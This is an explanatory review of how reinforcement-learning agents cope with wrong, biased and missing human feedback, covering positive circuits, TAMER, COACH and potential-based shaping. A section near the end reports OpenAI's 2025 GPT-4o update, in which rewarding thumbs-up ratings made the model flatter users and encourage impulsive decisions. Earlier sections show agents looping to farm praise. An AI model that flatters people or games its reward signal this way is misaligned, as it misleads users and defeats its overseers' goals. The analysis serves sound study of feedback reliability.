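# Reinforcement learning from unreliable human teachers: how agents cope with wrong, biased and missing feedback

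## How an agent learns from a person, and how the signal fails

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a human teacher, who guides the agent as it learns by praising or blaming what it just did, suggesting its next move, or sometimes taking the controls. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people could teach a machine much as they teach a child, and to John McCarthy, who in 1959 described a program that would take advice.

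The usual reason for having a person teach an agent is to speed up learning. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) points out that an agent can need millions of interactions with its surroundings to solve a hard problem. Few real robots would survive that many. Someone who already knows the task can spare the agent much of the search. But people also press the wrong button, misread the situation, answer late, and leave. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which covers robots that work alongside people, still names the uncertainty in human data as the key challenge.

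### The cup and the mark

In a simple example, a robot arm moves a cup along a row of five squares, numbered from the near edge of a table to the far side. The cup is on square 3, and a painted mark covers square 5. The arm can move the cup one square forward or back. The cup's position is the state, and the two moves are the actions. The designer assigns 10 points to the move that brings the cup onto the mark, minus 10 to pulling it off the near edge from square 1, and zero to every other move. These numbers are the environment reward. The task defines them, and the agent receives them whether or not anyone is watching.

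A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward shrinks by a tenth for each step it is delayed. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Moving the cup forward from square 4 has a Q-value of 10. Moving it forward from square 3 has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the reward comes one step later. Pulling it back from square 3 leaves it on square 2, where the best action has a Q-value of 8.1, so pulling back has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is 1.71 less than moving forward.

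The agent knows none of these values at the start. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it begins with guesses (say, zero everywhere) and corrects one guess after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward that followed, s′ the state the cup ended up in, and α a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. With α = 0.5, the first successful push from square 4 raises the estimated value of that push from 0 to 5. The next forward push from square 3 earns no reward, but it leads to square 4, now valued at 5, so its own value rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Over many attempts, these values spread backwards from the mark, one square at a time.

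It spreads only if the arm reaches the mark, and an agent that always took the move it currently guessed was best might never get there. So the agent has to explore, which means trying moves that don't currently look best. A common method, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Exploration lets the arm find the mark, but it also leads the arm to pull cups off the table.

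### What a teacher can send

The simplest signal is evaluative feedback, where the teacher says "right" or "wrong" after a move. Najar and Chetouani list versions given as a button press, a spoken word, a gesture, a number between −1 and 1, and even a reading of the teacher's brain activity. Advice comes before the move and names the action to take ("push it forward"). Researchers use these terms inconsistently, as Najar and Chetouani rightly complain, but the difference in timing is useful because an agent has to attach feedback to a past action and advice to a future one. Feedback also requires less knowledge from the teacher, who can recognise a bad push without knowing the best one. *CueLearner* (2025) uses an intermediate signal called relative feedback, in which the teacher indicates how the last action should change and need not supply the ideal one.

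To give a preference, the teacher watches two recordings of the arm moving the cup and picks the better one. From many such choices, the agent estimates the reward the teacher seems to have in mind. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that this form of feedback has become so dominant in training language models that many people treat it as the whole subject. Finally, the teacher may intervene and steer the arm by hand. *GAINS* (2026), a method for training robots under such supervision, records at each moment whether the human or the robot's own policy had control. From an intervention, the agent learns both that the teacher disliked where the cup was heading and what the teacher did instead.

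These signals can enter learning in two settings. In one, the teacher supplements the environment reward. The simplest method counts "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1 and adds that number to the task's reward. In the other, the teacher is the only source of reward, so square 5 no longer gives 10 points and the agent can learn about the mark only through what the teacher approves. *CueLearner* notes that access to an environment reward reduces the amount of human data an agent needs. An environment reward can also provide evidence against a wrong label, because a cup that lands on the mark earns 10 points whatever the teacher said about the push. An agent that relies only on the teacher has no such evidence. The two settings are harder to separate in real robot training because, as *GAINS* acknowledges, a human operator may be the one who declares the task a success.

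### Five faults

A random error is a slip. For example, the arm pushes the cup forward from square 3, and the teacher means to label the push "right" but hits the key next to it. The next time the arm makes the same push, the teacher labels it correctly. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) models the teacher's errors this way. It assumes that the person knows the answer and that noise between person and agent flips some of the labels.

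Bias pushes feedback in the same direction each time. Suppose a coaster lies on square 1 and the teacher believes that the cup belongs there. Even an attentive, quick and sincere teacher will then label every forward push "wrong". Misunderstanding the goal is only one source of bias. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in experiments with human trainers that whether people praise or blame a decision depends on how the learner currently behaves. A teacher might praise a forward push in the first minute but find the same push unremarkable in the twentieth. They argue that this is not a defect, because it makes useful training strategies possible, but it misleads an agent that treats each label as a fixed verdict on the action.

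Simulated teachers can also be biased. Harnack and colleagues simulated robot arms that had to reach a goal zone, with a teacher that reported a mistake whenever a movement took the hand further from the goal. If a plate stood between a cup and the mark it had to reach, such a teacher would report the necessary detour as a mistake every time. To prevent an agent from getting stuck permanently, they never let the teacher judge more than 99 per cent of moves.

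Feedback is sparse when a teacher who is present labels only some of the moves, perhaps one push in three. This is common. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded moves in the video game Pac-Man. The volunteers had nothing else to do, yet they stayed silent 30 per cent of the time on average. It is unclear how much this harms learning. Harnack and colleagues review studies that favour as much feedback as possible and others in which frequent feedback slowed learning. Their own experiments, on simulated arms with two to seven moving joints, pointed to no single best frequency, and the useful amount changed as the agent improved.

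When feedback is delayed, the agent can apply a correct judgement to the wrong move. Suppose a robot arm acts once a second and the teacher takes a second and a half to react. If the teacher says "right" to a forward push, the feedback arrives after the next move, which may have been an exploratory pull backwards. If the arm alternates between the two, every label lands on the opposite action, and a teacher who is never wrong appears to be always wrong. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, stress that some delay is unavoidable and add that a human comment may refer to a whole sequence of moves rather than to one.

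If the teacher is absent, say for an hour at lunch, the arm keeps pushing but receives no labels. The agent can't distinguish these pushes from ones that a teacher watched in silence, so part of the problem is inferring whether the teacher was there. Absence is also a practical problem because nobody is there to catch the cup.

Real teachers combine these faults. *GAINS* lists fatigue as one reason human interventions are inconsistent, and a tired person probably makes more mistakes, reacts later and comments on fewer moves.

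### Two numbers, and what they leave out

To test an agent against teachers of different quality, researchers need teachers whose quality they can set. Human teachers are expensive and become familiar with the experiment as it goes on, so most controlled studies use simulated teachers and vary two probabilities, which Griffith and colleagues labelled C and L. Consistency, C, is the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with the correct judgement. Feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the teacher gives any feedback after an action. A teacher with C = 1 is never wrong. At C = 0.5, a "right" or "wrong" carries no information. At C = 0, the feedback is always wrong, so an agent that knew this could reverse it and learn as much as from a perfect teacher. With L = 0.1, about one action in ten gets feedback.

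*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the same pair accuracy and availability, as do Bignold, Cruz and colleagues in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021). Bignold and colleagues built 36 simulated teachers, one for each combination of six levels of accuracy and six of availability from 0 to 100 per cent. They ran each teacher 100 times on a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The agent added the teacher's +1 or −1 to its environment reward. A little accurate feedback helped a great deal, with diminishing returns as it became more frequent. Performance fell quickly as accuracy declined, with the biggest drop at 40 per cent, where more than half the labels were wrong.

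The same paper lists seven ways in which human signals vary: accuracy, availability, goals that drift over time, a tendency to favour praise or blame, preconceptions about the agent, uneven knowledge of the task, and latency. Bignold and colleagues outline how to simulate the last five, but their experiment varies only accuracy and availability, which is typical of the field.

After every action, the usual simulation draws one random number to decide whether to give feedback and another to decide whether that feedback is wrong. Independent draws reproduce random error and sparse feedback well, but they don't reproduce delay or long absences. Harnack and colleagues call their random gaps "a good analogy for teachers taking breaks", which may be true of short breaks. But when the simulated teacher labels half of all moves on average (L = 0.5), the chance that any given run of 20 moves goes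 entirely unlabelled is about one in a million, while a teacher who goes to lunch leaves hundreds of moves in a row unlabelled. The two teachers may still have the same L when it is averaged over a day.

"Correct" is also hard to define when several actions are equally good. On a wide table, for example, two routes to the mark may be equally short. Griffith and colleagues assumed one optimal action per state and labelled only that action as optimal. Where a game offered several equally good actions, they put a small penalty on the extras to keep the assumption true. The simulated teacher that Cederborg and colleagues used treated one winning strategy as correct and marked moves from other winning strategies as bad. Its C was perfect by that standard, yet agents learned more from the volunteers.

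Work on preferences simulates a wider range of faults. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a published collection with five kinds of scripted teacher: one answers with some randomness, one gives more weight to the later part of a recording, one flips its answer by accident, one skips questions, and one declares near-equals equal. Giving more weight to the later part is a real bias. In the original collection, the teacher that skips questions does so when both recordings are poor, so its silence carries information. The adapted version shows only one recording at a time and drops answers at random, which makes this fault another case of L.

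### Why ten labels can be worth less than one

Bias is the most important omission, because C does not separate it from random error. Suppose one teacher mislabels 30 per cent of all examples at random, while another understands seven situations out of ten perfectly and always misunderstands the other three in the same way. Over all situations, both teachers' labels agree with the truth 70 per cent of the time, so both have C = 0.7.

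Suppose the agent collects ten labels on one action, the forward push from square 3, and goes with the majority. For the teacher who slips, the number of correct labels follows a binomial distribution with n = 10 and p = 0.7. The majority is correct with probability 0.85 and wrong with probability 0.05, and the labels tie with probability 0.10. With a hundred labels, the majority is correct more than 99.99 per cent of the time. For the other teacher, suppose this push falls in one of the three misunderstood situations, because of the coaster. That teacher labels it "wrong" all ten times and would do so another hundred times, so the probability of a correct majority stays at zero.

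The problem gets worse if the agent estimates its own certainty, because biased labels agree with each other and so look more reliable than noisy ones. Suppose the agent assumes that labels are independent and each correct with probability 0.7, and starts with even odds about the push. Each label then multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.7/0.3. The slipping teacher typically gives seven correct labels and three wrong ones, a surplus of four, which makes the odds about 30 to 1 for the right answer. The biased teacher gives ten wrong labels, which make the odds (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1, for the wrong answer.

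Cederborg and colleagues set C = 0.7 for their agent and assumed that a teacher's errors are independent. They note in a footnote that this is an approximation, since a person who misjudges a move once is more likely to misjudge it again. Most teachers presumably fall somewhere between making independent errors and repeating the same errors every time, and an agent cannot tell where from C alone.

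### What "robust" can mean

Papers in this field often describe a method as robust to bad feedback, but they mean different things by it. The weakest meaning is that the agent does no worse with the teacher than without one. Even this is hard to achieve. Griffith and colleagues compared four ways of using feedback in small versions of Pac-Man and the road-crossing game Frogger. In Pac-Man, with labels on every move but C at 0.55, three of the four methods collected less reward over 300 games than an agent without a teacher, and the fourth, which was their own, collected about as much. (The results table swaps the C and L values of two conditions, but according to the text the losses occurred when consistency was low.) This comparison also requires an environment reward, because an agent whose only reward comes from the teacher can't learn alone and so provides no baseline.

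A method may instead guarantee that the agent reaches the same final policy whatever the teacher does, so that bad feedback only slows learning. The agent used by Cederborg and colleagues always learned to play optimally in the end, because the labels influenced which moves it chose but only the environment reward changed its Q-values. They therefore compared average scores over the first 1,000 games, which on one board were 354 without a teacher and 413 with the volunteers' labels. The agent in the experiment by Bignold and colleagues had no such protection. It could not distinguish the teacher's numbers from the task's, and it could not recover as long as the wrong labels kept coming.

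Neither promise covers what happens during learning. An arm that drops fifty cups before it learns the right policy still reaches the same final policy, and it still does no worse than alone if it would have dropped sixty without the teacher. The third meaning of robustness is safe behaviour throughout learning, which is why a human operator in *GAINS* can take control in the middle of a movement. Individual errors matter here even when they have little effect on average. One mistaken "right" for a backward pull from square 1 may hardly change the final policy, but if the agent acts on it the next time the cup is there, the cup will fall to the floor.

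## Biased teachers and the choice of what feedback means

When a teacher says "right", the agent's designer has to decide whether the agent should treat it as a reward to maximize, a judgment that the action was correct, or a sign that the action was better than usual. The same bias in a teacher can ruin learning under one interpretation and do little harm under another, so the safest interpretation depends on which biases people actually have.

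### What people do with a reward button

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), in which 18 people were asked to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning in a kitchen that contained flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and had about 10,000 possible states. At any moment, participants could drag the mouse up to give a positive reward or down to give a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to mark the reward as being about that object. They were not allowed to tell Sophie what to do. All but one participant succeeded in teaching her the task.

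On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because an agent earns more praise as it improves. But Thomaz and colleagues found that most participants were already giving more praise than blame in the first quarter of each session, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on blame because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it and so seems to ignore it.

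Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency towards positive reward when they added up the rewards that 46 people had given in earlier experiments, either to agents playing Tetris or to the underpowered car in its valley. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game had given more praise than blame. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, by Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), ten students judged a car's moves. Their evaluations were 66.22 per cent positive, and no student gave fewer than 57 per cent. An agent that acts correctly two times in three deserves about that much praise, so Bignold and colleagues are too quick to count anything above 50 per cent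 as bias. The Tetris trainers whose agents played badly are better evidence of it.

People also reward actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Fifteen of Sophie's 18 teachers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. No correct step of the recipe ends that way, so they must have meant "pick that up next". Eight of them attached fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had just used. Her learning algorithm credited every reward to what she had already done, so a hint to pick up the bowl might have made her more likely to put down the eggs.

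It is less settled whether trainers give less praise as training goes on. Cobot, a software agent built by Isbell and colleagues, learned from the rewards of many users in an online chat room, and MacGlashan and colleagues mention that the project ran into trouble as feedback diminished. They cite other studies in which feedback also declined, but acknowledge that tiredness could explain this just as well as the agent's progress. Thomaz and colleagues expected the same decline, but their participants' rate of rewards rose over the first three quarters of training and averaged 0.77 per action. Several participants said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was working. Their pay, between $5 and $10, depended on how well Sophie baked, which may also have encouraged them to keep giving rewards.

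One way to avoid the bias towards praise is to ask teachers for advice on what to do, which is neither praise nor blame. Bignold and colleagues had ten more students advise the car to go left or right. All the participants had heard the best strategy beforehand. The advice was nearly twice as accurate as the evaluations, a difference far too large for chance, though late button presses may account for much of it. The advisers also gave feedback on almost twice as large a share of the steps as the evaluators did. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. It counts as significant in the paper only because Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at p = 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons. Many teachers can only judge what they see, though, and then the agent still has to deal with a surplus of praise.

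### The positive circuit

The most obvious way to interpret praise is as ordinary reward. Suppose the agent's only reward comes from the teacher with the cup and the painted mark. She gives +1 for each forward push, except the last, from square 4 onto the mark, which earns +5. She gives −1 for pulling the cup back, but she is lenient and gives 0 for one pull in five, so a pull earns −0.8 on average. Pulling the cup from square 4 to square 3 and pushing it forward again therefore earns an average of 0.2 for two moves, or 0.1 a move.

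With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of 0.1 a move is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

The final push earns 5, after which the attempt ends and the praise stops. Pulling the cup back from square 4 and pushing it there again is worth more. Starting the loop with the pull back lowers its exact value to about 9.5, but that is still well above 5. So an agent that has learned these values correctly gets the cup to square 4 and repeats the loop. It never finishes, although the teacher approves of every push towards the mark and disapproves of nearly every pull away from it.

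Whether the agent finishes or keeps looping depends on the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.98, a stream of 0.1 per move is worth exactly 5, the same as finishing, and the agent finishes if γ is lower. If the teacher gave 0.5 per move in the loop, γ would have to be below 0.9. With no discounting (γ = 1), the loop has infinite value, so no finite reward for finishing can match it. Better learning doesn't help, because the agent is already choosing the behavior that brings the most reward.

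Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. (In their example, a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 is worth 50, the value given in their text, but the formula beside it gives 100.) They first tested it on records of 19 people who had trained the car. They used each person's feedback to build a model that predicted the reward for any move, then trained a new agent on the model's predictions under various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, failing to reach the hilltop within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents at γ = 1 typically drove well at first and got worse as they learned more. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and all five went in circles. Across the 19 models, agents with higher discount factors received more predicted praise and drove worse.

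Those 19 people had trained an agent that maximized only immediate reward, however, and might have given different feedback to one that also considered future reward. So Knox and Stone recruited 42 trainers online and gave each an agent with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1. The task was a maze of 30 squares whose shortest route took 19 moves. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference in success between factors of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been. In 35 of the 42 reward models, at least one loop gave a net positive reward. This included half of the models from trainers who had blamed more than they praised. Even teachers who are not especially generous have difficulty avoiding such a loop.

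### Looking less far ahead, or never stopping

One remedy is to make the agent short-sighted. With a discount factor (γ) of 0, it considers only the reward for the next move, so a loop can't build up value. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects had all moved in this direction, though no one had pointed it out. Sophie, for instance, used a discount factor of 0.75. Another project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of its value.

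A short-sighted agent makes more work for the teacher. It can learn which move to make in each situation, but it can't learn that the mark is the goal and work out the moves for itself. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, say that this forces the teacher to micromanage. If somebody puts a plate in the cup's usual path, the agent will keep pushing against it until the teacher teaches it the way round, one move at a time. An agent that valued arriving at the mark could plan a detour itself.

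The other remedy lets the agent keep looking far ahead but stops the task from ending at the goal. When the agent reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start and rewards continue to accumulate. The final push is now worth 5 plus everything the agent can earn afterwards. If the cup goes back to square 3 each time, two forward pushes earn 6, or 3 per move, which is thirty times the loop's reward per move. In the maze, Knox and Stone found that agents trained this way did well at every discount factor below 1. They reported that this was the first time an agent had learned successfully from human reward while looking far ahead. They also found evidence that such agents learned where the goal was, rather than just the sequence of moves leading to it.

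But the maze was easier than most tasks, because the agent knew in advance how each move would change its position, and with only 30 squares it could recompute the value of every one about 40 times between moves. In larger tasks an agent can usually update only the situations near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit, performance dropped even without an ending, and they again suspected the surplus of praise. Presumably praise had already raised the value of the squares around the agent, while the goal, still far away, kept its starting value of zero. The remedy also requires the route to the goal to earn more reward per move than any loop does. That should usually hold, but it could fail if a teacher praises every small movement but not reaching the goal.

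### TAMER: predicting the verdict

Knox and Stone had already built the short-sighted reading into a method in 2009. TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", treats feedback as something to predict. The agent keeps an estimate R̂(s, a) of the feedback the teacher would give for action a in state s. In the simplest version, with one stored number for each state and action, a label h changes the estimate like this:

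R̂(s, a) ← R̂(s, a) + α [ h − R̂(s, a) ]

The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The rule is the Q-learning rule without the term for future value. The full method also spreads each label over several recent moves to allow for the teacher's reaction time. With α = 0.5, one "right" for the forward push from square 4 raises the push's estimate from 0 to 0.5, and one "wrong" for the pull lowers the pull's estimate from 0 to −0.5. The agent therefore pushes, and the cup reaches the mark.

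TAMER can handle generous labels because only the ranking of its estimates matters. If a generous teacher adds 0.3 to every label on square 4, both estimates there rise by 0.3 and the agent still pushes. A far-sighted agent that treats the labels as reward would collect an extra 0.3 per move for as long as it kept going, a discounted total of up to 30 at γ = 0.99.

An agent that estimates how much reward each move will earn does badly when a teacher's praise for the same move gets weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay, and then taught it to drive. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, and they gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward. Suppose its estimates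 had been 3 for staying and 2.5 for driving. With α = 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the estimate for staying to 2, so driving now looks better, and the praise has acted as a punishment because it was weaker than the agent expected.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

People presumably often give weaker praise for a familiar success, since they judge a move partly by how the learner currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues found that current behavior affects feedback when they asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ran from a mild electric shock to treats. Everyone trained the dog for three walks. On the third walk, the dog always avoided the green squares but took a longer route than necessary. On the first two walks,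 one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take the same long route, and the last saw it take the best route.

Everyone saw the same first step in the last walk, but the average feedback was +9.8 from the group that had seen the dog improve, −18.3 from the group that had seen no change, and −10.8 from the group that had seen it get worse. Only the differences between the first group and the other two were significant. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and the result comes from a single step. Still, it is strong evidence against treating feedback as a fixed judgment of the action.

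MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback estimates the advantage of an action, defined as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then following the agent's current behaviour, and V(s) is the value of following that behaviour from the start. In the earlier example, the cup is on square 3, reaching the mark earns 10 points, and γ = 0.9. If the agent always pushes forward from every other square and does so half the time from square 3, the advantage of a forward push from square 3 is 1.44. The advantage falls to 0.19 when the agent pushes forward from there nine times in ten, and to zero when it always does. A teacher who gave feedback this way would stop praising the forward push once the agent had fully learned it, but would still give −1.71 for pulling back.

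The dog's trainers only partly fit this description. A dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, yet the trainers who saw no change in its behavior punished it more harshly than any other group did. They seem to have compared the dog with the best route as well as with its past behavior. People probably combine the two standards, but the experiment can't show how much weight they give each.

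COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans") puts the advantage reading into practice. The agent stores no predicted rewards. It has a policy π, which gives each action a probability and depends on adjustable numbers θ, and it changes these numbers directly after each piece of feedback f:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more likely, so praise moves the policy in that direction and blame moves it in the opposite one. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions larger updates to compensate for how seldom they occur. Suppose the agent has one number for pushing and one for pulling, and a larger number makes its action more likely. The numbers start equal, so each action has a probability of 0.5. With α = 0.1, a single +1 for a push raises its probability to about 0.525. Even weak praise raises an action's probability,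 so the TurtleBot's accident can't happen. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

The same guarantee holds if the teacher adds a constant bonus to every action in a given state, because the bonus's effects on the different actions cancel on average. They may not cancel in a short session. The action the agent happens to take first gets the first bonus, which makes the agent slightly more likely to take it again and receive another.

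MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, COACH and a simplified TAMER (which adds up labels instead of predicting them) in a simulated grid with a row of squares to avoid. They used three simulated teachers, each suited to one of the methods. When the teacher rewarded each correct move, Q-learning got stuck in loops that kept earning reward, while the other two did well, TAMER slightly better. When the feedback was the exact advantage, COACH did best, and 29 per cent of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 attempts. When the teacher rewarded only arrival at the goal and penalised the bad squares, Q-learning did best, and COACH needed a version that applied each label to earlier moves too. Each method, as expected, did best with the teacher suited to it. No human teacher calculates exact advantages, so the case for COACH rests on its reasonable performance with the other two teachers.

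On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three and kept forgetting earlier ones. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately reduced praise over time and varied its strength, which is the kind of feedback COACH is designed for. With an untrained person giving feedback, the two methods might have performed more similarly.

### Thumbs up for flattery

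In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a setting like that of the cup and its teacher, but much larger. During reinforcement learning the model writes answers to prompts, and training scores them with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

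According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In what it calls an early assessment, the company says it believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

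OpenAI failed to catch the problem before release. It tested the update on a small number of users and looked at several measures, including how many thumbs up it got. The users liked it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the user data. If people reward flattery during training, they will also reward it in the test, so a test that counts thumbs up can't detect the bias, and adding more users only makes the wrong result look more certain.

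None of the readings above would have prevented this. There was no loop to break, and a short-sighted agent would have done no better, because each flattering answer earned its thumbs-up immediately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI in fact blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily. COACH's reading wouldn't have helped either, because if users honestly prefer flattery to the model's usual answers, flattery has a positive advantage by their standard.

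### When the labels are wrong about the goal

Reinterpreting feedback can remove a bias if the labels still contain information about which move is better. They usually do when teachers praise too much, or praise less as the agent improves. Rewards aimed at the next action are harder to correct for, because they contain information about a move the agent hasn't made yet, and both TAMER and COACH apply it to moves already made. For the next version of Sophie's kitchen, Thomaz and colleagues planned to change the interface so that teachers would give feedback with the left mouse button and guidance with the right.

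If a teacher is mistaken about the goal, the agent cannot recover the correct goal from her feedback. A TAMER agent trained by the teacher who wants the cup on the coaster learns to predict her labels and takes the cup there. A COACH agent does the same, and if her feedback matches the advantage as she sees it, the convergence guarantee still holds, but for the wrong task. Letting the agent look further ahead would only help it find a shorter way to the coaster. In their basic forms, both methods learn only from the teacher, so there is no environment reward to counter her feedback.

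## Limiting how far feedback can change what is learned

When a task has its own reward, the designer can let the teacher influence how the agent acts while it learns, but let the task's reward determine the final policy. This defence does not require estimating the teacher's reliability, but whether it works depends on where the feedback enters the learning algorithm.

### Adding praise to the score

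In reward shaping, the most common method, the agent adds the feedback to the environment reward and learns from the sum. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested it along with seven other combinations. ("MDP reward" is their term for the environment reward.) They started from a TAMER agent's finished model of a person's feedback, Ĥ(s, a). Reward shaping replaces the environment reward R with

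R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

where the weight β sets how many points a label is worth.

Suppose the teacher accidentally labels a pull back from square 4 "right". To keep the sums simple, assume she labels nothing else, so Ĥ is 1 for that pull and 0 for every other move. She made the mistake once, but the agent has stored it in a model and collects β points every time it repeats the pull. With γ = 0.9, pulling the cup back from square 4 and pushing it forward again forever is worth β / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3β. Finishing is worth 10. At β = 1 the agent still finishes, but at β = 2 the loop is worth about 10.5, so the best policy is to keep repeating the loop and never reach the mark.

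In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that cannot cause this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

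F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (The potential has to be zero once an attempt is over, or something would be left at the end.) The total depends only on where the agent started, so no route can earn more of it than another. The lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derive the same result from the equation that defines Q-values:

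Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Within a state, every action loses the same amount, and the ranking of actions stays as it was.

Even a potential that is exactly backwards doesn't change which action is best. Suppose the teacher who wants the cup on the coaster rates squares 1 to 4 at 8, 6, 4 and 2. On square 3, a forward push now brings a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2, and a pull back brings 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, so a new agent will go the wrong way at first. But once it has learned the full values, the push is worth 9 − 4 = 5 and the pull 7.29 − 4 = 3.29. The push leads by 1.71, the same margin as without her ratings. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) also state that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration but leaves the best policy unchanged.

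A good potential helps because it acts as a first guess at the value of each state. An agent that starts with the potentials as its Q-values and receives no bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that receives the bonuses. If the guess is perfect, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent hardly has to look ahead.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary unless the designer knows more about the task. Any other bonus will change the best policy in at least one task, though not in every task. For example, the slip on square 4 did no lasting harm at β = 1.

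Raw human feedback rarely meets the condition for potential-based shaping. With no discounting, the bonuses around any loop must add up to zero, but most of the reward models from the maze experiment contained a loop with a positive total. Griffith and colleagues add that missing and inconsistent labels also break the condition. A teacher could provide a potential directly by scoring every square, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, argue that people may find it difficult or impossible to express their advice this way.

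Knox and Stone converted teachers' feedback into a potential by giving each state the value of its highest predicted feedback. Of the eight ways they tested of combining feedback with reward, this one had the least effect. They suspect that feedback ranks the actions within a state but contains little information about which states are better. This is plausible, because a teacher who says "right" to every forward push gives squares 1 to 4 the same highest score, so the potential is flat across them and gives the agent no guidance. But their trainers had been teaching TAMER agents, which don't use information about states, and may have adapted their feedback to that.

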